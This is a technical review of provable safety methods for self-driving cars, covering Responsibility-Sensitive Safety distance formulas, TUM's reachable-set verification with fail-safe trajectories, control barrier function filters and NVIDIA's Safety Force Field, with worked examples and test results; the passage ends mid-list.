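RSS measures positions along and across the lane, and treats a curved lane as if it were straight. It expresses the position across the lane as a fraction of the lane's width, so a car that follows the edge of a widening lane counts as driving straight ahead, even though it is moving away from the lane's centre.

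The sideways safe distance follows the same pattern as the following distance. In the worst case, both vehicles accelerate towards each other during the response time and then brake their sideways movement until it stops. The safe distance has to cover both movements and leave a small margin μ. If u₁ and u₂ are the speeds at which the two vehicles are moving towards each other, then:

d_lat = μ + s(u₁) + s(u₂), where s(u) = uρ + a_lat·ρ²/2 + (u + a_lat·ρ)²/(2b_lat)

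This version covers vehicles that are moving towards each other or straight ahead. Suppose, using invented values, that the response time is 0.5 seconds, sideways acceleration is 0.5 metres per second squared, sideways braking is 1 metre per second squared, and the margin is 0.2 metres. Two cars driving straight ahead side by side then need about 0.4 metres between them. If one drifts towards the other at 1 metre per second, they need about 1.6 metres. The margin is necessary because no car keeps its sideways speed at exactly zero, and RSS ignores small fluctuations within this margin.

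Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, so under RSS, a situation on a road with several lanes is dangerous only when both distances are unsafe. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies the same condition to driving functions that run on a remote computer. The proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. If the ego vehicle is following a car in its own lane, the sideways distance is already unsafe, so the situation becomes dangerous when the gap ahead gets too short, and the ego vehicle must slow down. If two cars are side by side, the situation becomes dangerous when one drifts towards the other, and the drifting car must stop moving sideways.

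The rule against reckless cutting in follows from this. In the earlier lane change, the 65-metre gap between the van and the car behind it leaves 60 metres once the 5-metre ego vehicle has moved in. With the values used above, RSS requires 58 metres both ahead of and behind the ego vehicle, or 116 in total. As the ego vehicle moves over, it comes too close sideways to at least one vehicle that is already too close along the road. The proper response is to stop moving sideways, so the checker blocks the lane change. A cut-in that leaves enough room is acceptable even if the car behind has to brake for it.

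Suppose a car drifts into the ego vehicle's lane and keeps coming because its driver does not respond properly. The ego vehicle has met its basic duty by not moving towards that car, but the fifth rule also requires it to brake harder or steer away if it can find a manoeuvre that avoids the collision and restores a safe distance, assuming the other car continues as it is. At its start, the manoeuvre must also respect the ego vehicle's limits towards everyone else, so that the ego vehicle does not hit a different car.

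Oncoming traffic requires a different formula, because neither vehicle is behind the other. The safe distance is the sum of both stopping distances, and the vehicle on the wrong side of the road has to brake harder. Two cars each travelling at 20 metres per second, with the same response time and acceleration as before, need about 149 metres between them if the car in its proper lane brakes at 3 metres per second squared and the other at 4. The same approach covers a car that suddenly reverses towards the ego vehicle, where holding the ego vehicle to a follower's duties would make little sense.

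### Right of way and hidden road users

The definitions for parallel lanes give unreasonable results at a junction. A car approaching on a side road has a high sideways speed relative to the main road, so traffic there would have to slow down for every such car. RSS therefore uses the vehicles' routes and gives one route priority. The distance is safe if the vehicle without priority can still stop before it enters the other route. Otherwise, the distance may still be safe because the vehicle further from the crossing point can brake in time, or because the two vehicles would pass that point at different times.

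A traffic light only determines which route has priority. If another car has a red light but is stuck in the middle of the junction, the ego vehicle has to brake for it if it has enough room to do so, even when its own light is green. If the ego vehicle cannot tell which way another car will turn, it has to check every route that car could take.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat pedestrians in the same way, with different numbers. For someone standing on a residential street, a response time of half a second and an acceleration and braking of 2 metres per second squared give a distance of 50 centimetres in every direction. At a crossing where the pedestrian has a red light, the car need not slow down, because it may assume the person will stay on the pavement. If the pedestrian steps out anyway, the car must stop if it still can.

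Hidden road users are harder to handle because the car cannot respond to something it has not detected. If the car assumed that every building might hide a vehicle travelling at any speed, it could never pull out of a side road. RSS requires the car to expect road users in every hidden place, unless they would have to behave unreasonably to be there.

The model treats two kinds of behaviour as unreasonable, one of which is moving too fast for the place. When the ego vehicle passes a parked bus, it may assume a limit on how quickly a hidden car will emerge sideways. The paper extends this to a child behind a parked car, and lets the ego vehicle assume that a hidden pedestrian will not suddenly cut into its path. Children do run out suddenly, and the guarantee covers them only if the assumed pedestrian speed is high enough.

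The other unreasonable behaviour is failing to respond properly to someone else. Suppose the ego vehicle is following a car at 30 metres per second, and that car hides a stationary vehicle further ahead, then swerves around it at the last moment. The ego vehicle may assume that the driver ahead will keep a safe distance from anything on the road, so it has left only the usual 79 metres. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, it needs about 128 metres to stop. The fifth rule requires it to brake harder or steer away if possible, and at 8 metres per second squared it would stop in 71 metres. If its assumed braking had been stronger, it could legitimately have followed at a shorter distance, and might then have been unable to avoid a collision.

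Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions occur if every road user follows all of these rules, even when some areas are hidden from view, a result they call "utopia". It shows that the rules are consistent with each other, but it does not predict how many crashes will happen in traffic where many people break them.

### When the ego vehicle brakes harder than the leader

The proof for the following distance assumes that b_ego is smaller than b_lead, a condition that Hasuo states explicitly and calls crucial. If the ego vehicle has better brakes than the lead vehicle, the formula gives a shorter distance, which can be too short.

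Sidorenko, Fedorov and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Complete Safety Framework for Longitudinal Driving*, analyse a leader travelling at 18 metres per second and an ego vehicle at 15. The leader can brake at 4 metres per second squared and the ego vehicle at 6, and the ego vehicle accelerates at 3 during the response time. For a response time of 0.8 seconds, the ego vehicle's total stopping distance is 38.2 metres and the leader's is 40.5. Because the ego vehicle's stopping distance is shorter than the leader's, the RSS formula requires a distance of 0 metres.

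The gap between the cars changes as follows after the leader starts to brake:

| Time | Leader's speed | Ego vehicle's speed | Change in gap since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 18.0 m/s | 15.0 m/s | 0 m |
| 0.8 s | 14.8 m/s | 17.4 m/s | +0.2 m |
| 2.1 s | 9.6 m/s | 9.6 m/s | −1.5 m |
| 3.7 s | 3.2 m/s | 0 m/s | +1.0 m |
| 4.5 s | 0 m/s | 0 m/s | +2.3 m |

When the ego vehicle begins to brake, it is 2.6 metres per second faster than the leader. Its stronger brakes reduce the difference by 2 metres per second every second, so the speeds become equal 1.3 seconds later. The gap shrinks until then and grows afterwards, and the cars stop further apart than they started. The RSS formula compares only the stopping points, so it does not account for the smallest gap, which occurs while both cars are still moving.

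If the cars start 1 metre apart, they touch after about 1.4 seconds, at a speed difference of about 1.5 metres per second. The corrected distance for this situation is:

d_min = (v − v_lead)ρ + (a + b_lead)ρ²/2 + (v − v_lead + (a + b_lead)ρ)²/(2(b_ego − b_lead))

The first two terms add up to how much the gap shrinks during the response time. In the example, this is −0.16 metres, because the gap grows slightly. The last term is the distance lost until the speeds are equal, which is 2.6² / 4 = 1.69 metres. The total is 1.53 metres.

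This formula applies only if the ego vehicle has the stronger brakes, is faster than the leader at the end of the response time, and would then stop before the leader does. With the speeds and accelerations in the example, these conditions hold for response times between about 0.43 and 1.33 seconds. The shortfall in the RSS distance is largest, at about 2.7 metres, for a response time of 0.89 seconds.

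Sidorenko and colleagues credit Koopman, Osyk and Weast with discovering the problem, but point out that the earlier correction lacked a condition about which car stops first. With a response time of 2 seconds, the correction required a gap of 38.2 metres when 32.2 were enough. After such a long delay, the ego vehicle is so much faster than the leader that the gap keeps shrinking until the ego vehicle stops, so the original formula is correct.

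The error arises when engineers set b_ego higher than b_lead, for instance for a car with good brakes behind a heavily loaded lorry. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a higher b_ego for automated cars because they can brake more effectively than human drivers. Braking harder than the assumed minimum does not by itself cause the error. If the engineers have set b_ego to 4 and b_lead to 8, and the ego vehicle actually brakes at 9, the guarantee still holds because the vehicle is further back at every moment than the proof assumes. A metre or two matters more than it would at normal following distances when vehicles drive very close together to save fuel, which is the application Sidorenko and colleagues have in mind.

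Their method also allows shorter distances when the engineers know how the ego vehicle behaves during the response time. For example, an adaptive cruise control that is already easing off will not accelerate at full power before the emergency brakes act. The engineers can replace the assumed constant acceleration with any curve that the real acceleration never exceeds. The closer the curve is to the real acceleration, the shorter the required distance.

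### Swerving instead of braking

In the original model, swerving is an extra measure for when someone else has behaved badly, and it does not reduce the distance the ego vehicle must keep. *Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving* (De Iaco, Smith and Czarnecki, 2020) calculates how much closer vehicles could follow each other if they could rely on swerving into a free lane.

At high speed, swerving takes less distance than braking. With a sideways acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, a car moves 2 metres to the side in about 1.4 seconds, almost regardless of its speed. At 30 metres per second, it travels 42 metres in that time, whereas braking to a stop at 4 metres per second squared takes about 113 metres. Swerving distance grows roughly in proportion to speed, while braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the advantage of swerving increases as the car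 goes faster.

RSS models a car as a point that can accelerate sideways independently of its forward movement. De Iaco and colleagues use a more realistic model that includes steering geometry and the swing of the car's corners in a turn. Their swerve consists of two arcs at constant speed, one into the next lane and one to straighten up. They derive safe distances for all four combinations of leader and follower each braking or swerving.

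A follower also has to consider the vehicle beyond the leader, because the leader may swerve and reveal that vehicle braking. The model therefore doubles the response time for the vehicle two places ahead, since the reaction has to pass through two vehicles. A proof by induction along a line of traffic shows that no vehicle hits another if all of them keep the resulting distance.

With a response time of 0.1 seconds, this distance is up to 42% shorter than the one for braking alone. The advantage begins at 8.1 metres per second if the follower brakes at 2 metres per second squared, at 11.4 if it brakes at 3 and at 14.6 if it brakes at 4. Every distance includes the road covered during the response time, so the percentage saving would be smaller with a more typical response time of half a second. The team compared its swerves with those of a detailed simulation that included tyre forces. Under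 the same acceleration limits, the distances differed by 0.7% to 7.7%.

The proof assumes that no vehicle brakes and swerves at the same time, that no vehicle returns to its old lane once it has committed to a swerve, and that all vehicles keep moving forwards. A human driver in an emergency may well violate the first assumption. The shorter distance also depends on the next lane staying free. If another car draws level with the ego vehicle, the ego vehicle can no longer swerve and is immediately too close to the leader to rely on braking.

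### What "responsibility" means

Under RSS's narrow definition, a road user is responsible for a collision if it did not obey the limits of the proper response. When all road users can see each other, at least one vehicle in any collision must have broken these limits, because the proof rules out collisions when every vehicle obeys them.

When part of the road is hidden from view, neither vehicle in a collision may be responsible. For example, the car in front may swerve around a stationary vehicle that it had hidden from the ego vehicle, and the ego vehicle may then hit the stationary vehicle. The ego vehicle made only permitted assumptions, and the stationary vehicle did nothing. The driver who swerved did not respond properly but was not part of the collision, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether that driver can be blamed.

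Researchers also use RSS to assign responsibility in simulated crashes. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) replays each collision with the other vehicle's movements unchanged but replaces the tested car's reaction with that of a reference model. If the reference model avoids the crash, the tested car could have avoided it too. The main reference model brakes gradually, as a competent and careful driver would. RSS is one of two other reference models used to check whether the verdict depends on the choice of model.

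Hasuo argues that the five rules could help settle liability, because a manufacturer could show that its car had followed them and someone else had not. He concedes that his proof that a proper response complies with the rules is informal, because the rules have no exact mathematical definition. The formulas can establish whether a car kept a certain distance and braked as required, but a court deciding legal fault would still have to judge whether that distance and braking were reasonable care in the circumstances.

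Legal responsibility could differ from responsibility under RSS in the case of the pedestrian at the red light. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, and the car hits them at full speed, the car is not responsible under RSS. But a court might ask whether the pedestrian was a small child, whether the car had detected that, and why it had not slowed down.

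## Worst-case prediction and a safe stop kept in reserve

Matthias Althoff, Christian Pek and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) work with areas of road, whereas RSS sets required distances between pairs of road users. Their safety layer calculates every place that other road users could lawfully occupy over the next few seconds. It lets the ego vehicle follow a plan only while the vehicle has a reserve manoeuvre that avoids all those places and ends somewhere safe. The fullest account is *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020), a doctoral thesis that BMW supported.

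Before the thesis, Althoff, Stursberg and Buss (2007) described an early version of the idea in *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Cars using Verification Techniques*. Althoff and Dolan (2014) tried a later version in an automated car at Carnegie Mellon University, described in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*. TUM's *Formal Methods for Active Trajectory Verification* describes a project with Ford on the same subject. The checks run during the drive because every traffic situation is different, and there are too many to verify in advance even if engineers group similar ones, as Pek, Koschi and Althoff argue in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*.

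### Reachable sets

A reachable set contains all positions a vehicle could occupy at a given time, within assumed limits on its behaviour. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second and may brake or accelerate at up to 8 metres per second squared. After t seconds, its front bumper has moved forward by at least 20t − 4t² metres and at most 20t + 4t². After two seconds, the bumper is between 24 and 56 metres ahead of where it started. It can reach any point in between if the car brakes or accelerates less hard. If the car is 5 metres long, it could occupy any point from 19 to 56 metres ahead.

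Measurement errors enlarge the set. If the measured position could be wrong by 1 metre and the speed by 1 metre per second, the front bumper could be anywhere from 21 to 59 metres ahead after two seconds. The checker also combines the sets for all moments within a short interval, so it cannot miss an overlap that occurs between two samples, as the simple overlap test can.

Calculating the exact reachable set of a real car, with its tyres and steering, takes too long for use on the road. Pek uses a simpler model, in which a vehicle can change its acceleration instantly to any value within the limit. The modelled vehicle can make every movement the real one can, and some it cannot, so its reachable set contains the real vehicle's set. The ego vehicle therefore avoids the real set if it stays out of the larger one. But the checker may reject a plan because of a movement that no real car could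 make.

### How traffic law shrinks the sets

Reachable sets grow quickly. On a two-lane road, a set based only on physical limits would soon include an oncoming car swerving into the ego vehicle's lane, and hardly any plan would pass. Pek therefore removes movements that would break certain traffic rules. He takes most of these rules from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a treaty that 78 countries have adopted. Drivers of other vehicles must:

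- not reverse in their lane;
- not exceed the speed limit by more than a chosen factor;
- not leave the road or move into a lane meant for traffic in the other direction;
- keep a safe distance when they follow the ego vehicle or merge in front of it;
- not endanger the ego vehicle while it overtakes them, for example by speeding up.

For the car in the example, a strict speed limit of 25 metres per second and the ban on reversing have the following effect:

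| Time | Front bumper, physical limits only | Front bumper, with the two rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 16 to 24 m | 16 to 23 m |
| 2 s | 24 to 56 m | 24 to 48 m |
| 3 s | 24 to 96 m | 25 to 73 m |
| 4 s | 16 to 144 m | 25 to 98 m |

The rules for pedestrians let them use a narrow strip at the edge of the road. They may cross only at roughly a right angle and not in front of passing vehicles. Their assumed top speed comes from an industrial standard for people working near machines.

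If the developers leave out a rule, the sets become larger and the ego vehicle drives more cautiously, but the guarantee still holds. An incomplete list of rules is therefore acceptable, though it leads to more false interventions.

If a road user breaks a rule, the checker stops assuming that they will obey it and calculates a larger set of positions they could reach. For instance, once a car has crossed the centre line, the checker no longer assumes that it will stay on its own side. This protects the ego vehicle's later plans. However, the manoeuvre already in reserve was safe only if other road users obeyed the rules, and it may lead through the space that the other car is now entering. Pek's guarantee doesn't cover this case, and his system only tries to reduce the harm.

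Human drivers often break at least one of these rules. In *Can Automated Road Vehicles Harmonize with Traffic Flow*, Althoff and Lösch measured distances between more than 8,500 vehicles recorded on a boulevard and a highway in the United States in 2005. Assuming that all vehicles could brake at 8 metres per second squared and that human drivers needed two seconds to respond, they found that drivers were too close to the vehicle ahead in 52% of measurements on the boulevard and 61% on the highway. The figures leave out vehicles more than five safe distances apart. With a response time of 0.3 seconds, which the researchers considered realistic for an automated car, the same distances were too short in 3% of cases on the boulevard and 1% on the highway.

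An automated car could thus follow about as closely as people do and still be able to stop, provided it detects everything around it. Lane changes are more of a problem, because immediately after another vehicle merged, the gap behind it was too short even for the faster response in 11% of cases on the boulevard and 14% on the highway. In Pek's model, the merging drivers in these cases would have broken the rule on merging.

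### The checking procedure

The safety layer sits between the planner and the control module. For each new plan, it goes through the following steps:

1. The planner proposes an intended trajectory, typically several seconds long.
2. The checker calculates where every other road user could lawfully be during that time.
3. It finds the last moment on the intended trajectory from which the ego vehicle can still reach safety. It will approve the plan only up to this moment.
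4. From there, it calculates a fail-safe trajectory, which avoids all the reachable sets and ends in a safe state. The ego vehicle may come to a stop in a suitable place, for example, or follow another vehicle at a safe distance.
5. If both parts are ready in time, the checker stores them, and the car drives the approved part of the plan.
6. If not, the car continues with what it has already stored. It finishes the previously approved part and then carries out the fail-safe trajectory attached to it.

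The planner keeps making proposals in the meantime, and the car returns to normal driving as soon as one passes.

Suppose the ego vehicle is 30 metres behind a van, both are travelling at 20 metres per second, and both can brake at 8 metres per second squared. The planner proposes to hold this speed for six seconds. If the van brakes fully at once, it stops after 25 metres, which puts its rear bumper 55 metres ahead of the ego vehicle's current position. The ego vehicle also needs 25 metres to stop, so it has to start braking within the next 30 metres, or 1.5 seconds. The checker approves at most the first 1.5 seconds of the plan and adds a braking manoeuvre that brings the vehicle to a standstill.

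Half a second later, the van is still travelling at 20 metres per second, and the next plan passes in the same way. The ego vehicle can follow the van like this for an hour without braking. If the van brakes hard, the next plan fails and the ego vehicle carries out the stored stop.

A recorded lane change in Munich shows how keeping a safe fallback in reserve lets a planner start a manoeuvre that may not be safe to complete. The ego vehicle planned to merge in front of a car approaching from behind in the left lane. If that car had accelerated to the speed limit, as it lawfully could, completing the lane change would have caused a collision. The checker still approved the start of the manoeuvre because the ego vehicle could swerve back into the right lane, where the driver behind had to keep a safe distance. At the next check, 0.6 seconds later, the gap was still large enough, and the ego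 vehicle completed the lane change.

### Finding a manoeuvre that ends safely

The fail-safe trajectory has to end in a safe state because of the horizon problem. Pek gives an example with two possible overtaking trajectories, each 3.5 seconds long. Neither touches another vehicle. The first ends at 10.3 metres per second, and the second ends 2.7 metres further along the road at 11.1 metres per second. The ego vehicle can still stop safely after the first, but it inevitably hits another vehicle after the second.

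Pek calls a state invariably safe if the ego vehicle can avoid collisions indefinitely from there. Calculating all such states exactly would take too long, so the checker uses two simpler conditions. The ego vehicle must either be far enough from the vehicle ahead to brake in time, or have enough room to swerve into a free lane and stop there. In the overtaking example, this calculation took less than 0.3 milliseconds. The simplified conditions excluded some states that may have been safe, but never by more than 3.1 metres.

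Finding the fail-safe trajectory is harder. If a pedestrian is standing in the road, the ego vehicle may be able to pass on the left or on the right, but a path halfway between the two hits the pedestrian. An optimiser that starts on one side may never find a better solution on the other. Pek's software first calculates the ego vehicle's reachable set and removes everything that other road users might occupy. It selects a corridor from what remains, for instance the one to the left of the pedestrian. It then calculates the forward movement and uses it to calculate the sideways movement. Both calculations are convex optimisation problems inside a corridor, so any solution that cannot be improved by small changes is the best one overall. Standard methods solve such problems quickly.

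### Why the ego vehicle always has a safe manoeuvre

As with RSS, the proof is by induction:

1. The ego vehicle starts in a safe state, such as standing in a parking space. Its first fail-safe trajectory is to stay there.
2. Suppose that it has a verified fail-safe trajectory at some later check. If the next plan passes, it receives a newly approved stretch and a new fail-safe trajectory. Neither can lead to a collision with anyone who drives or walks lawfully.
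3. If the next plan fails or never arrives, the ego vehicle uses the fail-safe trajectory it already has. That trajectory is still valid, because the sets used to verify it included everything others could lawfully do in the meantime.

In both cases the ego vehicle has a safe manoeuvre at the following check, so it has one throughout the drive.

The proof does not depend on how the planner works. The planner can be a neural network, and its developers can retrain or replace it without invalidating the proof. It only has to propose trajectories that the car can physically drive, so the checker does not work with a network that outputs only steering and pedal commands. A bad planner will make the car brake often, but it cannot cause a collision as long as the assumptions hold.

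This approach assumes that the ego vehicle follows its fail-safe trajectory accurately. In test drives, Pek recorded deviations of up to 2.25 metres, which he acknowledges could cause a collision in the worst case. As a possible remedy, he assembled fail-safe trajectories from a library of 16,000 one-second movements, each with a known maximum deviation. The checker can then test the full width of road that the vehicle might use. In one trial, this wider path extended beyond the edge of the road.

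The proof also applies to the mathematical method and not to the prototype's C++ and Python code, which Pek had not formally verified.

### Legal safety compared with RSS

Pek proves a property he calls "legal safety". A plan is legally safe if it cannot lead to a collision, whatever lawful behaviour other road users choose. If a collision happens and the assumptions about the ego vehicle hold, another road user must have broken a rule.

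*Highly Automated Driving on Highways based on Legal Safety* (Vanholme, 2012) used the term "legal safety" earlier and more broadly, to mean designing an automated car around traffic rules so that it could share motorways with human drivers, without special equipment in other cars or on the road. Vanholme's system predicted lawful and unlawful movements of the vehicles it detected, and assumed worst-case vehicles just beyond the range of its sensors. There would be no accidents if everyone obeyed the rules, and defensive driving would prevent most accidents if someone broke them. If the human driver could not take over when needed, the car would stop on the emergency lane. Vanholme left open whether a crash between such a system and a driver who breaks the rules would be ethically acceptable.

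Legal safety and RSS both promise that the ego vehicle will not cause a crash, on the assumption that others behave within limits. They differ in how they check this and in what the ego vehicle does when a check fails:

| | RSS | TUM's method |
|---|---|---|
| What the checker calculates | A required distance for each pair of road users | The areas that each road user could occupy over time |
| What the ego vehicle does in danger | Obeys limits on its acceleration | Follows a complete stored manoeuvre |
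| Several road users at once | The strictest limit applies | One manoeuvre has to avoid all the areas |
| Main computing task | A few formulas for each pair | Prediction and optimisation of a trajectory |

For a car following another in the same lane, the two methods are similar, since Pek's condition for braking in time is also a safe-distance formula. They differ more when only a swerve can avoid a collision. RSS requires the ego vehicle to look for an evasive manoeuvre in an emergency, whereas TUM's checker has already calculated one and tested it against all nearby road users. Reachable sets also follow the lanes on the map, so the same procedure covers junctions and bends.

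RSS is easier to compute and inspect than TUM's checker, because an engineer can work out by hand why it required a certain distance. TUM's checker relies on an optimiser, which can fail to find a fail-safe trajectory even if one exists. The ego vehicle then uses the previous fail-safe trajectory, so the failure causes a false intervention rather than a crash.

### Tests on a track

In August 2018, Pek carried out 127 test runs with a BMW 7 Series on a closed track, at no more than 15 metres per second. The stationary obstacles were foam dummies. For safety, all moving road users existed only in the car's software.

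In some runs, the safety layer supervised a planner that Pek had designed to be dangerous. It chose speeds at random, weaved from side to side and did not react to obstacles. In one run, the BMW accelerated to about 10 metres per second towards a foam car. After seven seconds, the fail-safe trajectory took over and stopped the BMW directly in front of the foam car. In another run, the BMW swerved into the next lane while travelling at 13 metres per second.

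In two further runs, a simulated car cut in and braked hard. In one, it started 54 metres ahead and the BMW braked. In the other, it started 45 metres ahead, Pek allowed the use of the shoulder, and the BMW swerved onto it. According to Pek, the vehicle stayed safe in all the experiments. The experiments show that a real car can carry out such manoeuvres in both rain and sunshine, but not how often the method would fail in traffic. In the runs with pedestrians, for example, Pek timed the pedestrian's first step into the road so that the car would have to swerve.

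### Tests with recorded traffic

Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff presented the method in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020. According to TUM's own account, *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, the software looks three to six seconds ahead. In simulations based on test drives in Munich, it prevented accidents without making the car drive worse.

Pek's thesis describes three such situations in detail, one of which is the lane change above. In another, the ego vehicle had to turn left across oncoming traffic and a cycle lane. The checker could not rule out a collision with an oncoming car until a cyclist had passed, so the ego vehicle stopped before the junction and turned afterwards. Pek repeated the test with a planner that ignored all other road users. The ego vehicle then braked much harder, at up to 6 metres per second squared, but still turned safely after standing for less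 than two seconds.

In the third situation, a man looking at his phone walks along the pavement and then steps into the road. The fail-safe trajectory slowed the car in time with all three planners that Pek tried. But before the man stepped out, Pek had removed the rule against crossing for him, and suggests that in practice a separate prediction module could decide when to do this. With the rule in place, the man's reachable set would have stopped at the edge of the road, and the checker might have approved a plan to drive past him. The result therefore depends on detecting in time that a pedestrian is about to break the rules.

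### How often the checker would intervene

To measure how cautious the method is, Pek recorded four drives by a human driver in afternoon traffic on a 17-kilometre route between Munich and Unterschleißheim. He later ran the checker on the recordings, taking the intended trajectory to be the one the car would follow if the driver held the current steering and acceleration for six seconds. He reports the drive with the most rejections, in which the checker rejected 101 of 6,157 trajectories, or 1.6%, over 21 minutes.

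Pek examined each rejection by hand and considered 47 of them justified:

| Reason for rejection | Number | Pek's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Justified |
| Very uncertain sensor data | 18 | Justified |
| Pedestrian suddenly entering the lane | 3 | Justified |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the prediction | 33 | False alarm |
| Optimiser found no solution, for unknown reasons | 14 | False alarm |
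| Vehicle leaving the mapped area to park | 7 | False alarm |

The percentage is low partly because checks were so frequent, at almost five per second. On average, there were nearly five rejections per minute, although some came in quick succession during a single event. For example, all seven rejections in the last row came from one parking car. That event would also have led to the longest intervention, unnecessarily slowing the ego vehicle from 13.6 to 8.9 metres per second.

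Most of the false alarms occurred because the checker had no right-of-way rules, so it predicted that oncoming cars would turn across the ego vehicle's path. Adding these rules would probably remove about a third of all rejections, but the ego vehicle would then depend on oncoming drivers giving way.

Pek also reports no missed interventions, but this follows from his definition, which counts a situation as safe if the checker finds a manoeuvre that avoids a collision whatever other road users lawfully do. Showing how well the definition matches real danger would require a separate test against actual crashes.

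Prediction took 20.1 milliseconds on average, and computing the fail-safe trajectory took another 16.1. The total of about 36 milliseconds was fast enough for the test car, which updated its picture of the surroundings about five times a second. In a later paper, Pek writes that existing methods of this kind are still too slow for planners that produce 20 or more plans per second. Such planners leave at most 50 milliseconds for each check, and some checks could take longer than that even though the average is lower.

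Frequent interventions could also be unpleasant for passengers. Pek had 31 people use an adaptive cruise control in a driving simulator, with and without the safety layer. They felt significantly safer with it in four of five scenarios and rated it significantly more comfortable in three. However, the safety layer had an advantage in this comparison because only the version with it received information about cars cutting in.

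### A test with a learned planner

Pek also tested part of the method on a planner that learned by trial and error in a simulation of a three-lane motorway. Every 3.5 seconds, the planner chose whether to stay in its lane, move left or move right. Its only reward was for driving close to its desired speed. The safety layer calculated which of the three manoeuvres would keep the car in an invariably safe state throughout, and the planner could choose only from those.

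After training, the planner drove in ten simulated scenarios of just over eight minutes each, with about 50 other vehicles on the road. It caused no collisions and averaged 17.3 metres per second, compared with a desired speed of 19.5. When Pek switched the safety layer off, the same planner crashed in nine of the ten scenarios, after 30 to 412 seconds.

The result supports the claim that the checker needs no information about how the planner works internally. It probably overstates how much the layer would improve a typical learned planner, because this one had never needed to learn to avoid collisions. The layer had removed dangerous choices during training, and the reward did not include safety. A planner trained on human driving would already avoid most of these crashes, and its remaining errors might be of a different kind.

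## Correcting an unsafe command instead of rejecting it

When a plan fails TUM's check, the car switches to a complete stored manoeuvre. A safety filter instead changes the proposed command only as much as needed to keep the vehicle inside the safety envelope. If the planner requests slightly too much acceleration, the filter reduces it and leaves the rest of the plan unchanged. The filter processes every command this way, many times a second.

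### Control barrier functions

Many safety filters use a control barrier function, a number h calculated from the current positions and speeds. It is zero or positive while the car is safe and negative otherwise. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −k·h

The left side is the rate at which h changes, and k is a rate constant that the engineers choose. The condition allows h to fall quickly when it is large, more slowly as it nears zero, and not at all at zero. If h starts at h₀ and the car always obeys the condition, after t seconds h is at least h₀e^(−kt), which is never negative. A car that starts safe therefore stays safe, a property called forward invariance.

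The guarantee is only as good as the choice of h. The distance to an obstacle would be a poor choice, because a car one metre from a wall at 15 metres per second still has a positive distance but cannot avoid the crash. A better choice subtracts the distance the car needs to stop:

h = d − v²/(2b)

Here d is the distance to a stationary obstacle, v is the speed and b is the braking the car can achieve. As long as h is positive, the car can still stop in time.

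The filter then has to find the nearest allowed command. *PC-Diffuser* (Ku and Lyu, 2026) gives the standard form of this optimisation. Among the commands u that the car can carry out and that satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one with the smallest ‖u − u_proposed‖², the squared difference from the planner's command. If the planner's command already satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. When a command includes both steering and acceleration, the engineers also have to decide how large a change in steering should count the same as a given change in braking.

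### A worked example

Suppose the ego vehicle is 30 metres from a stationary obstacle, is travelling at 15 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The rate constant is 1 per second. The planner proposes to accelerate at 1 metre per second squared.

1. The car needs 15²/(2 × 5) = 22.5 metres to stop, so h is 7.5 metres.
2. For an acceleration a, h changes at a rate of −v − va/b, which is −15 − 3a metres per second. Under the proposal, h would fall at 18 metres per second.
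3. The condition allows h to fall at no more than 1 × 7.5 = 7.5 metres per second. So 15 + 3a must be at most 7.5, which means that a must be at most −2.5.
4. The allowed value nearest to +1 is −2.5, so the car brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared.

If the planner keeps proposing to accelerate, the filter keeps overruling it, and the braking gradually increases:

| Time | Speed | Distance to obstacle | h | Braking |
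|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 15.0 m/s | 30.0 m | 7.5 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 1 s | 11.7 m/s | 16.5 m | 2.8 m | 3.8 m/s² |
| 2 s | 7.6 m/s | 6.8 m | 1.0 m | 4.3 m/s² |
| 3 s | 3.2 m/s | 1.4 m | 0.4 m | 4.4 m/s² |

After that, the car creeps closer to the obstacle but never touches it, so in practice engineers would subtract a margin from d. A checker that acted only when h reached zero would let the car accelerate for another 0.4 seconds and then brake at the full 5 metres per second squared until it stopped.

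The rate constant k determines how early the filter acts. With k = 0.5, the car would have to brake immediately at 3.75 metres per second squared. With k = 2, it could hold its speed, and with k = 2.4 or higher, the filter would leave the proposal unchanged. A low value gives early, gentle braking but more false interventions.

The filter can also fail when the assumptions in its formula are wrong. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3.5 metres per second squared, it needs 32 metres to stop, and the crash is already unavoidable even though the filter still calculates h as 7.5 metres. A half-second delay before the brakes act would use up the entire 7.5 metres.

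The filter has one condition for each road user. In RSS, the limits on forward acceleration never conflict because they all act in the same direction. If the filter can also steer, the conditions can conflict. For example, the car may have to move left to avoid a cyclist and right to avoid an oncoming car, and there may be no command that satisfies both conditions. In such cases, engineers often let the optimisation violate a condition slightly and penalise the violation, but the guarantee then no longer holds.

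### NVIDIA's Safety Force Field

NVIDIA's Safety Force Field deals with this problem by always allowing one action. *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) starts from the principle that everyone in traffic should brake, or do something at least as good, before it is too late. Each road user has a safety procedure. For a car, this means braking at least as hard as a fixed schedule requires until it stops, while bringing its sideways movement to zero.

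A road user's claimed set consists of the positions it could occupy during this procedure and the times at which it could occupy them. The set covers all levels of braking from the minimum the procedure requires to the hardest physically possible. The front edge of the set matters for a following car, which might travel that far before stopping, and the rear edge matters for the car ahead, which might stop sooner than expected.

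If two claimed sets are about to overlap, the Safety Force Field bars any action that reduces the overlap less than the safety procedure would. The software calculates how small changes in steering and acceleration affect the overlap, and marks each combination as acceptable or not. The results agree with common sense:

- A car that gets too close to the one ahead has to brake. The car ahead may do as it likes, since even braking fully is no worse than its safety procedure.
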